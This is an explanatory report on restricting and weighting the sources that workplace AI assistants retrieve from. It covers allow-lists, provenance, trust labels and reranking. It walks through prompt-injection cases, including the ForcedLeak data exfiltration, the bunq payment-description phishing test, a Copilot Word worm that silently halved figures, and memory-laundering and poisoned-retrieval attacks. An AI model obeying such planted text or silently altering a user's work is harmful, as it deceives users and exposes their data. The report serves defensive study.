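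The server log is better evidence than the chat, which looked normal in PromptArmor's test. But the log can also be empty because the model never tried to open the page. In that case the test doesn't show whether the list is enforced, and the model may try to open the page another time. The administrator needs evidence that the software refused the request, such as the error `url_not_allowed`, which Anthropic's fetch tool returns when its rules block an address.

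Anthropic recommends two checks after an administrator installs the file that defines the fixed set of MCP servers for Claude Code. The command that lists servers should show only the company's own, and an attempt to add a made-up server should fail with a message about company policy.

Each test should start in a new session, because a running session can keep its old settings. The tests are also worth repeating after software updates, which can change what the allow-list blocks. For example, older versions of Claude Code checked the servers in the company's fixed set against the allow-list, and some administrators may have relied on that check to keep a few of them off. Anthropic later removed the check for most of those servers, so any that it had blocked load without notice when a user first opens the new version.

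## Who decides what goes on the list, and how is it kept current?

A company can enforce its list of approved sources perfectly even when the list is wrong. Suppose the finance team has written a supplier handbook, and in September the purchasing employee asks that the assistant be able to search it. Someone must decide whether the handbook is good enough to base answers on, and they or a colleague must notice when it no longer is.

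The person who approves a source should be neither the person who asked for it nor its owner. Otherwise the entry shows only that finance trusts its own handbook. The approver could be an information governance manager, who fills in an entry like this:

| Item | Supplier handbook | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Someone has to correct errors |
| Purpose | How to register and pay a new supplier, but not the terms agreed with any one supplier | A source can be good for one question and poor for another |
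| Writers | Three finance staff | Anyone who can write here can put text in front of the model |
| Review of changes | A second member of finance approves each revision | One stolen account can't change the text alone |
| Freshness | Revised every quarter | A missed revision is an early warning |
| Licence | Four pages come from a trade association's guide | The association may allow reading but not copying into an index |
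| Sensitivity | Internal, with an appendix of suppliers' bank details | The appendix should stay out of the index |
| Approval | 1 October, by the information governance manager | An auditor can ask for the reason |
| Expiry | 30 September next year | The entry lapses unless the owner renews it |

Who writes for a source deserves more attention than the source's reputation. In the Icelandic test of web search against an edited archive, Einarsson and colleagues found that reviewers had flagged eight citations of Vísir, a mainstream news portal that 61% of the public rate as politically independent. Every Vísir page the reviewers called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public.

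Before approving the handbook, the company should test it on a copy of the index. It could ask the assistant 50 past questions with and without the handbook, checking for answers that get worse as well as new ones. Suppose the handbook lets the assistant answer nine more questions but makes two correct answers wrong, because a worked example still uses the old 60-day term. The owner can then fix the example before anyone relies on it.

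### Provenance records, hashes and signatures

The most detailed official criteria are in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Much of it concerns training data, but it also covers the data that AI systems use in operation. The agencies advise companies to use authoritative sources wherever possible and to log the path that data takes through the system. They recommend a signed, append-only ledger, in which old entries can't be altered, so that nobody can change the data unnoticed. They also say that a system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so a summary of a confidential appendix would usually be confidential too.

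The RAND guide *Data Provenance* lists signals for scoring a source, including its citation count and its author's institution. These suit scientific papers better than company rules. Few people cite a payment policy, and an outdated wiki page may well have more links than the current policy. Inside a company, it is more useful to check whether a document's owner has authority over the rule. The guide's checks on individual documents, including metadata, authorship, hashes and digital signatures, are easier to apply to company documents.

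To sign a document, its author uses a private key to produce a signature from the document's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the rightful owner signed it, because a thief could have used the key.

A signature also doesn't prove that the text is true, current or free of hostile instructions. If the company signs its policies, the archived policy with the 60-day term still has a valid signature, because nobody has altered it. The agencies make a similar point about content credentials, which are signed details of who made a file and how they edited it. These details help to establish where a file came from, but not whether its content is true.

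The agencies want the person who makes each revision to sign it, and this works well for the handbook. The approver can record the hash of the approved version, and the indexing software can hold back any other version until a second person has checked it. A staff wiki changes too often for that, so the company would in effect be approving the wiki's writers and its review process. Web pages are harder still, because a news page changes daily and a new hash shows only that the page has changed, not whether the change matters.

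A fixed update schedule can also be a weakness. The agencies describe how someone could add false text to Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, which would preserve the text even if volunteers soon corrected the page. They cite an estimate that attackers could have altered as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. An index that copies the company's wiki on a fixed schedule has the same flaw. One remedy the agencies suggest is to freeze edits long enough for review before releasing a snapshot. The company could index a wiki revision only after it has stood for a day or a second person has approved it.

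### Lapsed domains and withdrawal

An expiry date makes removal the default. If nobody renews the handbook's entry by 30 September, the assistant stops searching the handbook, and the first person who needs it will ask why it's missing. Some events should trigger an earlier review, such as the owner leaving the company, a change in who can edit the source, or the sale of a website.

A lapsed domain is the most dangerous kind of stale entry, because a stranger can buy it and the system will still trust it. Salesforce's Agentforce, which runs AI agents on customer records, had a flaw known as ForcedLeak that let an outsider put hostile instructions into a web form for sales enquiries and have the agent send customer data to a website. Salesforce's list of permitted domains should have blocked this, but the security company Noma found that one domain on the list had expired and was for sale,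 according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to 28 July 2025 and the main fix to 8 September. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. The new list needs the same upkeep as the old one.

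ForcedLeak involved a list of places to send data, but a list of places to read from can fail in the same way. The agencies warn that an attacker can buy enough expired domains to poison a large public dataset for as little as $60, though it often costs about $1,000. A company with 20 approved websites can check their registrations every month at almost no cost.

Deleting an entry from the list is only the start of a withdrawal. The company also has to:

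- remove the source's chunks from every index, including test copies
- clear stored answers and cached pages that came from it
- disconnect any live connector that can still reach it
- find copies in other sources, such as an onboarding guide that repeats the wiki's 60-day term
- ask a question that only the withdrawn source could answer, and confirm that the assistant can't answer it

The company should keep the old list entry and the retrieval records for later audits.

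Reviewing sources takes staff time. Suppose a company reviews 80 internal sources once a year and 20 websites every quarter, and each review takes 45 minutes. That makes 160 reviews and 120 hours a year, or about three working weeks. With 1,000 sources in the same proportions, the reviews would take most of one person's working year, and reviewers under that pressure may renew entries without reading them.

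### Microsoft's list of 100 sites

Microsoft is about to withdraw the best-documented allow-list in a workplace assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the SharePoint sites where a company keeps shared documents, and it shows employees only what they have permission to read. But many companies had set those permissions carelessly. Berry (2024), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results*, reported that some had found Copilot returning sensitive information that too many people were allowed to open, a problem known as oversharing.

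Microsoft announced Restricted SharePoint Search on 6 March 2024 and made it generally available on 24 June. It let an administrator choose up to 100 sites for Copilot and company-wide search. Devine (2024), in *Introducing Restricted SharePoint Search to help you get started with Copilot*, presented it as a way to gain time to review permissions. Copilot showed staff a notice that their administrator had restricted what it could search.

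The restriction had several exceptions. According to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, employees could still get results from:

- their own email, chats, calendars and files in OneDrive, Microsoft's personal storage
- SharePoint sites they visited often
- files that someone had shared with them directly
- files they had viewed, edited or created

The last three together covered only the latest 2,000 items. In Microsoft's example, a marketing specialist called Alex works at a company whose budgeting site has badly set permissions. Copilot answers Alex's budget questions from that site before the restriction, but afterwards only if Alex has recently opened the site's files or someone has shared them with Alex.

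These exceptions make sense when the goal is to prevent oversharing, because an employee who has already read a file learns nothing secret when Copilot finds it again. But they also leave the mailbox open, which is the easiest route for hostile text. The EchoLeak email would have reached Copilot no matter how carefully the administrator chose the 100 sites. The list could only have reduced the number of internal files the attacker could reach.

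Microsoft's advice on choosing sites also focused more on who could read them than on who could write to them. *Curate the allowed list for Restricted SharePoint Search* told administrators to start with sites they knew to be safe, add the most active and most shared ones, and then review permissions with the sites' owners. It suggested that sites with the most "Anyone" links, which open files without a sign-in, might be great candidates. Such links can also allow editing, so a list built this way could favour sites that strangers can write to. The list hides the neglected budgeting site, even though that site may have only a few careful authors.

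The 100-site limit allowed more than 100 sites, because a hub site, which groups related sites, counted as one entry and brought in all its associated sites. In Microsoft's example, a human resources hub has eight associated sites. A list of 100 hubs that size would cover 900 sites, and someone would have to check the permissions on each one.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) called the older feature "a horrible but expedient solution". By then Microsoft had introduced Restricted Content Discovery, a deny-list that hides chosen sites from Copilot and company-wide search and leaves the rest available. On 18 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would block new use of the older feature from 31 July 2026 and retire it by 31 January 2027, with no extensions. Microsoft will not convert existing lists, and it warns that hidden content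 may become discoverable if a company does nothing.

Berry (2026), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, attributes the retirement to the feature's 100-site limit and its restriction of ordinary search, even for staff who didn't use Copilot. The replacement is part of a separately licensed product, so some customers may have to pay for it.

Restricted Content Discovery has better controls over who decides. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, a company can let the people who run each site change the setting, but they must give a written justification, which goes into the audit log. On a site with more than 500,000 items, a change may take over a week to reach Copilot. Restricted content stays in the index so that legal searches still work.

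At first, the deny-list exempted files the employee had recently used. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that such files would no longer appear in Copilot or search if they came from a hidden site. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) notes that permissions stay the same, so employees can still open those files directly. The setting applies only to SharePoint sites, so the change does not address hostile email.

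### When each kind of list works best

Suppose a company has 2,000 SharePoint sites, 40 of which hold sensitive material, and staff create another 300 a year. A deny-list of the 40 sensitive sites leaves 1,960 available, while an allow-list of 100 ordinary sites covers only 5% of the total. The deny-list is better if the company's own staff write all the text and the main danger is that an employee reads something they shouldn't.

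But if 2% of the new sites are sensitive, six a year will be open to search until someone notices. An allow-list would keep out those six, but also the other 294 new sites. The company can't get the same protection by putting all 1,900 unlisted sites on Microsoft's deny-list, because Microsoft warns that overusing it makes answers incomplete and slows search.

The case for an allow-list over a deny-list is stronger when outsiders can write the text, because no one can list every hostile website in advance. Mistakes in an allow-list also tend to get noticed, since staff complain when the assistant can't answer.

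*AI Data Security* calls lists of trusted domains "ad-hoc and insufficient" for data collected from across the web. It favours consensus, such as accepting a fact only if it appears on many different sites. That makes sense for training datasets too large for anyone to review, but it doesn't help with the supplier question, because a hundred websites could agree on 45 days and all be wrong about this company. A list of twenty websites with named owners and expiry dates is also much less ad hoc than the lists the paper criticises.

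A company can therefore use both a deny-list for internal sites, where the concern is confidentiality, and an allow-list for the web and anything else that outsiders can write to. Software has to enforce both lists. When Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted domains in the model's instructions as a preference, the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%.

### The cost in coverage

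To measure what restriction costs, the company can collect 200 real questions and have staff check which ones each set of sources can answer. Suppose all the sources together can answer 184 of them, and the approved sources can answer 161:

$$\frac{184 - 161}{184} = \frac{23}{184} = 12.5\%$$

The restriction loses one in eight of the answerable questions. Coverage of all 200 questions falls from 92% to 80.5%, a drop of 11.5 percentage points, so the company should state which figure it means. With a sample of this size, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 18% of answerable questions.

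Knowing where to find the 23 answers is more useful. If seven are on wiki pages, the company can check those pages and move them into the policy library, which cuts the loss to 16 questions, or 8.7%. If 13 are in emails about particular suppliers, work on the library won't recover them unless someone starts recording such agreements outside email.

The loss may be smaller than the number of excluded documents suggests. In the simulated company that Sun and colleagues built, formal documents answered far more than their share of the questions that had identified source documents:

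| Source | Share of documents | Share of questions that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki (Confluence) | 1% | 24% |
| Support tickets (Jira) | 1% | 21% |
| Chat (Slack) | 56% | 17% |
| Email (Gmail) | 24% | 11% |

These shares depend on the questions the researchers chose to generate, and a real purchasing department may need its email much more.

Real measurements are scarce, and the closest comes from Einarsson and colleagues. Of 179 questions that reviewers judged in both versions, open web search answered 82 that the edited archive did not, and the reverse was true for eight. The archive's age explains part of that gap.

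In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied an assistant that searches about 240,000 edited articles in the Danish national encyclopedia and declines to answer if it finds nothing. On 1,000 real queries, vector search found sources for 62.6%. Combining it with keyword search raised that to 72.2%. Having a model write a hypothetical answer and then searching for similar text raised it to 86.4%. The approved collection was the same each time, so when an assistant finds no source, a company may need better search rather than more sources on its list.

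They also found that invented test questions can mislead. The gap between the last two methods was 14.2 percentage points on real queries, but 32.9 points on keyword queries written by a model. The company should therefore take its 200 questions from its own retrieval records. Even those may understate the loss, because staff stop asking an assistant questions it has failed to answer before.

### Do restrictions drive staff to other tools?

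An employee who can't get an answer from the approved assistant may paste the supplier's email into a personal one, where the company has neither a list nor a record. Surveys suggest that staff often use unapproved tools, though the figures vary widely because the questions differ:

- Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside their IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.
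- IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 49% of 2,000 British and American employees used unapproved AI tools. The survey came from BlackFog, a security company with an interest in the problem.
- Gartner found that 88% of employees with access to a company's AI also used personal AI tools for work, mainly to save time, according to Dynamic Business.

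Some staff bypass their company's AI tools and do the work by hand instead. In a WalkMe survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, 54% of workers said they had done this in the previous 30 days (Fortune, 2026).

None of these results separates the effect of restricting sources from other causes, such as slow tools, missing training or fear of losing a job. There is therefore very little evidence that a tighter list drives staff to outside AI services, though the idea is plausible. A company could test it by restricting sources in half its departments first and using its network logs to compare how often each half visits those services. It could also have the assistant link to the request form whenever it can't find an answer, so that an employee who needs the supplier handbook can request it.

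## What goes wrong when an approved source carries hostile text?

When a company approves a source, it also accepts text from everyone who can write there. The tianpan.co article *Your RAG Corpus Trust Boundary Is Whoever Can Write to Its Sources* distinguishes controlling the software from controlling the text. A company may own the indexing software, the embedding model and the database, and still index product reviews that strangers write. The article advises companies to ask whether they trust everyone who can write to a source, and to plan for the worst of those writers rather than the average one.

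One dishonest writer can compromise an approved source because a search returns individual chunks. If 4,999 employees write honest wiki pages and one plants a false payment term, a search can still return the false page if it matches the question, no matter how many honest pages there are about parking and holidays.

Suppose that in any year one person in 1,000 turns hostile or loses their account to a thief. If these events are independent, the chance that this happens to at least one of a source's *n* writers is:

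$$1 - 0.999^n$$

| Source | Least trusted writer | Chance in a year | Less obvious way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy library | One of 12 editors, or a thief with an editor's account | 1.2% | A law firm's template that an editor uploads |
| Staff wiki | One of 5,000 employees, or a thief with an employee's account | 99.3% | A customer's complaint that an employee pastes into a page |
| Mailbox | Anyone who sends an email | Near certain | A supplier's brochure that a colleague forwards |
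| Web | Anyone who publishes a page | Near certain | Readers' comments on a reputable site |

The 99.3% figure means that the company can't assume every wiki writer is honest. The chance of an attack is lower, because most hostile employees and account thieves have no interest in the assistant.

Requiring a second editor to approve each change would make the policy library much safer. On the same assumptions, the chance that two or more of the 12 editors are hostile or compromised in a year is about 1 in 15,000. But hidden text doesn't show on the formatted page, so editors should review the plain text that the indexing software extracts.

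### One record can have several writers

Internal databases often contain text from outsiders. The company's purchasing system might hold this record:

| Field | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | 20418 | The purchasing system |
| Payment term | 30 days | The finance team |
| Company name | Hartwell Packaging | The supplier, on a registration form |
| Bank details | Account ending 4417 | The supplier, on the same form |
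| Delivery notes | "Please use the rear gate" | The supplier |

Some systems store each row of a table as one chunk, which would put the finance team's payment term and the supplier's notes in the same passage. The company would then have to trust both or neither. If it stores and labels the fields separately, the assistant can answer the question about payment terms using only the field finance wrote.

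The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's agents came in through the "Description" box of the sales-enquiry form, according to The Hacker News. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4. Salesforce's fix limits where its agents can send data, but strangers can still write in the box.

### The €0.02 transfer at bunq

A bank's transaction database can carry hostile text because the sender writes the description of each payment. The database otherwise looks very safe, since the bank runs it, customers can't rewrite past payments, and every payment comes from an identified account.

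Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, explain how their security company, Blue41, used that field to steer the assistant of bunq, a European online bank with more than 20 million customers. Their test had four steps:

1. The attacker sent the customer €0.02, with hostile instructions in the description.
2. The customer opened the bank's app and asked the assistant a routine question, such as a request to see recent transactions.
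3. The assistant fetched the transactions, including the attacker's, and placed them in the model's context.
4. The model followed the instructions and showed the customer a fake request from the bank to confirm their identity again.

The attacker needed no access to the customer's phone or account. The message was also more convincing than an ordinary phishing email, because it appeared in the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions. A permission check would not have helped, since customers are allowed to see their own payments.

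bunq already had filters against hostile text. Blue41 found that a crude injection set off a filter with high confidence, while a more careful one was hard to tell from ordinary transaction data. The description only became dangerous once the assistant put it in front of a model.

Blue41 and bunq discussed four remedies: keeping unnecessary descriptions out of the context, separating data from instructions, restricting links in answers, and monitoring for unusual output. They then confirmed that bunq's changes had fixed the flaw, but Vissers and Van hamme don't say which remedies bunq chose or how often the attack had worked. Blue41 sells such monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it.

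The simplest remedy is to leave out the descriptions, which aren't needed when a customer asks for their balance. This fails when a customer asks which payment covered the March rent, because the answer may be only in the description.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes the same problem at a bank other than bunq. That bank's assistant accepted hostile text from payment references and an invoice PDF. The bank fixed the flaw on 15 July, two days after the report.

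### Instructions that spread between Word documents

At bunq, the hostile text stayed in the field where the attacker put it. In *Context Collapse, Part 3*, Måløy (2026) showed that such text can also move into documents employees create.

Måløy, a data scientist, tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word with a source document that contained hidden instructions. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, Copilot halved every financial figure in the quarterly report it was drafting and copied the hidden instructions into the report, without telling the user about either change. If a colleague later used that report as source material, Copilot could repeat both changes without the original document.

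For the attack to work, the document has to enter Copilot's context, either because a user attaches it or because Copilot finds it while searching the user's files. Smith, in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, points out that nobody has shown the attack working when a person merely opens or shares a document. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* adds that spreading to each further document requires another drafting or editing step with Copilot. Smith also notes that Måløy's report contains no evidence of attacks on real organisations.

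Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The employee uses it to draft a financial report and shares the result. That report has an employee as its author and may be stored in an approved library, so the assistant could retrieve it even if the allow-list excluded the website.

Microsoft tried two fixes before Måløy published:

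| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the flaw |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft released a new editing feature, "Edit with Copilot", as its first fix |
| 9 April | Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, but a new version did |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy repeated the attack on GPT-5.6 |
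| 28 July | Måløy published, with the attack still working |

Microsoft said it had addressed the findings and had safeguards at several points. Måløy said no robust fix existed for the wider class of attack. Both statements can be true, because a fix can block one wording and miss another. Måløy thinks the weakness is in the design, because a model has to process a text to check whether it is hostile, and by then the text is already influencing the result.

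Morris II, an earlier attack built by researchers, spread between email assistants. Willison (2026) had seen many documents with hidden text, but none with text designed to copy itself.

How far hostile text spreads depends on how often people reuse documents. If each infected report becomes a source for three new ones, and the text is copied into half of them, each report infects 1.5 others on average. A single report then leads to about 58 new infected ones in the tenth round. If the text is copied into only a quarter of the new reports, the average falls to 0.75 and the spread dies out. A defence that often fails can therefore still stop the spread, though it may not protect the first few reports.

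### How outside text loses its origin

Text can also reach a trusted location through ordinary work. Suppose a supplier writes in an email that the company pays all new suppliers within 14 days, which is false:

| Step | Where the claim is now | Recorded author |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier sends the email | The employee's mailbox | The supplier |
| The assistant summarises the email thread | The employee's notes | The assistant, acting for the employee |
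| The employee pastes the summary into a page on new suppliers | The staff wiki | The employee |
| An editor uses the page to write a list of common questions | The policy library | The editor |

Each entry in the last column is accurate, but someone who checks the policy library will find only the editor's name. The W3C standard's *wasDerivedFrom* relation could preserve the chain of sources if every program recorded it. Pasting usually breaks the chain because it copies the words into the wiki without their history.

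Summaries are harder to trace than copies because a search for the original wording may not find them. They can also make an outsider's text look like the user's own. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that keep short memories of earlier work. In one example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a particular workflow for future set-ups, and the assistant stores this as the user's workflow.

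Xu and colleagues had small open models write such memories without tracking sources. On tests drawn from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, at least 96% of the memories presented outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. Rewriting text as a memory can also remove the obvious signs of an attack. In another set of tests, attacks still succeeded 52% of the time after a content filter checked the memories. Larger models, or models told to track sources, might do better.

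Long conversations create a similar problem. When the context becomes too long, many assistants replace the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that compaction is harder to control than stored memory. A memory program selects what to keep, so a company can add a check at that point. A compaction program has to process the whole context, and the record of who wrote what is lost as the text is merged.

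### Passing trust labels to derived text

The software can stop text from gaining trust as it moves by attaching a trust level to each text and working out the level of anything derived from it. It should do this without asking the model, because a hostile email can contain a false claim that the user has approved it.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use a standard rule from computer security. Derived text is no more trusted than its least trusted input, and at least as confidential as its most confidential input. With numbered levels, the rule is:

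$$\text{trust} = \min(t_1, \dots, t_n) \qquad \text{confidentiality} = \max(c_1, \dots, c_n)$$

Suppose the company gives reviewed policies a trust level of 3, other staff writing 2 and outsiders' text 1. For confidentiality, 1 means that all staff may read a text and 2 means that only named employees may. The assistant then summarises one policy page and one email:

| Text | Trust | Confidentiality |
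|---|---|---|
| Policy page: new suppliers are paid after 30 days | 3 | 1 |
| Supplier's email: "your terms with us are 14 days" | 1 | 2 |
| Summary of both | 1 | 2 |

The summary might say that the policy is 30 days but the supplier claims 14. The first half is correct but still gets level 1, because the email could have contained an instruction to misstate the policy. The company can keep the policy sentence at level 3 by having software copy it directly into the answer, so that it never passes through the model.

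The software also has to keep labels attached to data it stores. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an assistant saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the software has dropped the label, the account number looks as if the user supplied it.

The rule also applies to decisions. If the assistant opens a file only because an outside email mentions it, whatever it does next depends partly on that email and should carry the email's trust level. Xu and colleagues point out that a trusted tool doesn't make its contents trusted, so an approved mailbox connector still delivers level 1 text.

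The drawback is that low labels accumulate quickly. Suppose 20% of the chunks in the index come from outsiders and each context holds five chunks, chosen independently. The share of answers that include at least one outside chunk, and therefore get level 1, is:

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The problem grows if employees save those answers and the company indexes them. Once saved answers made up half the index, about 44% of its chunks and 94% of new answers would be at level 1. Employees would then see the warning on nearly every answer and learn almost nothing from it.

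The loss of usefulness is greater when the assistant has to act on what it reads. Girrens and Wang measured this on AgentDojo with a system that blocks actions based on text with too low a label. Enforcing the labels cut the share of tasks their assistant completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on tasks spread over several requests. With the labels enforced, the type of attack they tested succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Much of the blocked work was legitimate, because many office tasks depend on outside data. Paying an invoice, for example, usually requires an account number from the supplier.

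Researchers are looking for less wasteful rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls passing labels through a language model an open problem, and says that for now the output has to carry the labels of everything in the context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) mentions the alternative of finding the inputs that influenced an answer and regenerating it from those alone. If the email didn't influence the original answer, the new one can take the policy's higher level.

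*GIF* (2026) instead estimates how strongly each labelled piece of text influenced the output. Raising a label based on this estimate is riskier, because attribution methods sometimes miss text that mattered. Generating the answer again is safer, because text removed from the context can't affect the new answer.

Another option is to keep the untrusted text away from the main assistant. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a temporary copy of the assistant reads the text and returns only a value from a fixed set. For the number of days in the supplier's email, the set could be the whole numbers from 1 to 120. A number can't carry an instruction, but the copy could still return 14 when the figure in the signed contract is 30. The company therefore shouldn't treat the value as trusted just because it has the right form.

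### Which attackers does restriction stop?

Supporters of allow-lists can reply that restriction still leaves fewer places to plant text and makes the culprit easier to find. How far this is true depends on the attacker and on which sources remain open:

| Attacker | Policy library only | Policy library, mailbox and supplier records | What the company can find afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous web author | Stopped, unless an editor copies the page | Stopped on the web, but can send an email | A web address, if anyone recorded it |
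| Correspondent | Stopped, unless an editor copies the email | Not stopped | An email address, possibly a false one |
| Supplier | Stopped, unless an editor copies its text | Not stopped | A business with a contract |
| Insider who edits policies | Not stopped | Not stopped | A name and the exact change |
| Thief with an editor's account | Not stopped | Not stopped | The name of the account's owner |

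The number of open sources matters less than who can write to them. If the company blocks retrieval from the web but allows it from the mailbox, the anonymous web author can send an email instead. Blocking the web still helps somewhat, because one web page can reach every employee whose search finds it, while an email reaches only its recipients. To reach all 5,000 staff by email, an attacker would have to send far more messages, which gives the company's mail filters more chances to detect the attack.

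Being able to trace the culprit mainly deters people with something to lose. A supplier risks its contract and an insider risks their job, but someone using a throwaway email address risks very little. Tracing also happens after the damage. In the bunq test, the bank could have looked up the account that sent the €0.02, but by then the customer might already have answered the fake request.

TechRadar reports that Måløy wants documents written with AI to include a record of their sources and the model's edits. He accepts that this would not prevent an attack, but it would speed up the clean-up by letting a company trace infected text to the first document and find the other copies.

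If an attacker used an editor's stolen account to change 30 days to 60, the library's history would show that the editor made the change. Before blaming the editor, the company should check the sign-in records for an unfamiliar device or location.

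## Can sources be weighted by trust instead of being admitted or excluded?

An allow-list gives every approved source full standing and every other source none. That suits the staff wiki badly, because most of its pages may be correct and some cover subjects that no policy does. A company can instead search all its sources and make chunks from the more reliable ones rank higher. The simplest method multiplies each chunk's similarity to the question by a reliability rating for its source:

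$$\text{score}(q, d) = \text{sim}(q, d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

Here *q* is the question, *d* is a chunk, and λ(*s*) is a rating between 0 and 1 for the source *s* that contains *d*.

Suppose the employee rewords the supplier question, and the current policy now has a similarity of 0.78. An attacker has planted a page that gives the term as 10 days. The page copies likely wordings of the question, as in PoisonedRAG, and has a similarity of 0.86.

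| Chunk | Similarity | Source's rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (30 days) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.741 |
| Planted page, on the staff wiki | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.430 |
| The same page, in a more trusted source | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.774 |

Similarity alone would put the planted page first. With trust weighting, a planted page on the wiki falls well below the policy, and would stay there even with a perfect similarity of 1. But it ranks first if the attacker gets it into a source rated 0.90. The defence fails once the attacker can write to any source rated above 0.741 / 0.86, or about 0.862. Even on the wiki, the planted page could come first for a question that the policy library doesn't cover. An allow-list without the wiki would have kept it out.

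### A test on health documents

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from July 2026, tested this formula on 120 health documents, ten of which contained false or misleading medical claims. The ratings ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers to 0.30 for AI-generated text, with government pages at 0.90 and blogs at 0.50. For each of ten questions, the software took the 15 documents most similar to the question, applied the ratings and kept the best five.

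| Average share of the top five | Similarity only | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents | 48% | 72% |
| Planted documents | 32% | 28% |

The ratings improved relevance much more than security. The share of planted documents fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two, and every question still returned at least one planted document. Ratings can increase that share when they lower the rank of legitimate documents from low-rated sources. For example, a planted forum post rated 0.40 can outrank a legitimate page of unknown origin rated 0.35.

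The test also favoured the method because every planted document was accurately labelled "user-generated" or "AI-generated" and so received a low rating. An attacker who can label a page "government" avoids the penalty, and the researchers found that falsely labelled documents were harder to suppress. A company's software should therefore base the label on where it found the text and which account wrote it, and ignore any information about the source in the document itself.

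The study also tried an optional smoothing step, which raises a document's rating according to its three nearest neighbours in the index:

$$\lambda_{\text{smoothed}}(d) = \lambda(d) + 0.10 \sum_{n} \text{sim}(d, n) \, \lambda(n)$$

Smoothing made little difference in this small collection, and it could help an attacker. Suppose a planted page with a rating of 0.30 imitates government pages closely enough to have three of them as neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.8. Its rating rises to 0.30 + 0.10 × 3 × 0.8 × 0.90, or about 0.52. A peer-reviewed paper with the same neighbours can rise only from 0.95 to 1, because the software caps ratings at 1.

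### Setting the ratings

The researchers chose their ratings by judgement, and a company could do the same using the criteria it applies to an allow-list. RAND's signals for scoring a source include topical match, but a company should leave that out of the rating because the formula already multiplies by similarity, which an attacker can raise.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, argue that a source's reputation may not match its actual reliability. Their system estimates reliability by checking sources against each other:

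1. A model answers a set of test questions from each source separately.
2. For each question, the software takes the most common answer as provisionally correct.
3. It calculates how often each source agreed with those answers, ignoring questions the source couldn't answer.
4. It gives sources that agreed more often a larger vote, and repeats the process until the votes settle.

With *N* sources, a source that agrees a fraction *w* of the time gets a vote of *Nw* − 1. If a company has four sources and its policy library agrees 90% of the time, the library's vote is 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6. A source that agrees 50% of the time gets 1, so the library can outvote two such sources but not three.

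Weighting sources by how often they agree with each other saves staff from checking facts by hand, but agreement doesn't show that a source is correct. When the finance director changes the payment term to 45 days, the policy library may be the only source with the right answer. If the test includes a question about that term, the library's weight falls because it disagrees with the outdated sources.

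### Answering from each chunk separately

A trust rating affects whether a chunk reaches the model, but it doesn't limit the chunk's influence once it is in the context. One hostile chunk can then determine the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that limits this influence. The model answers the question from each chunk separately, so a hostile chunk can corrupt only the answer drawn from it, and the software then combines the answers.

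Suppose the software retrieves five chunks about payment terms. The honest ones all give 30 days, and the planted ones give 10.

| Planted chunks | Answers of "30 days" | Answers of "10 days" | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 30 days |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 30 days |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 days |

Xiang and colleagues prove that the attacker can't change the result of a simple vote if the winning answer's lead among the honest chunks is larger than the number of planted chunks. With one planted chunk, the lead is four, so the answer is safe whatever that chunk contains. With three, the lead is two, so the proof doesn't guarantee the answer.

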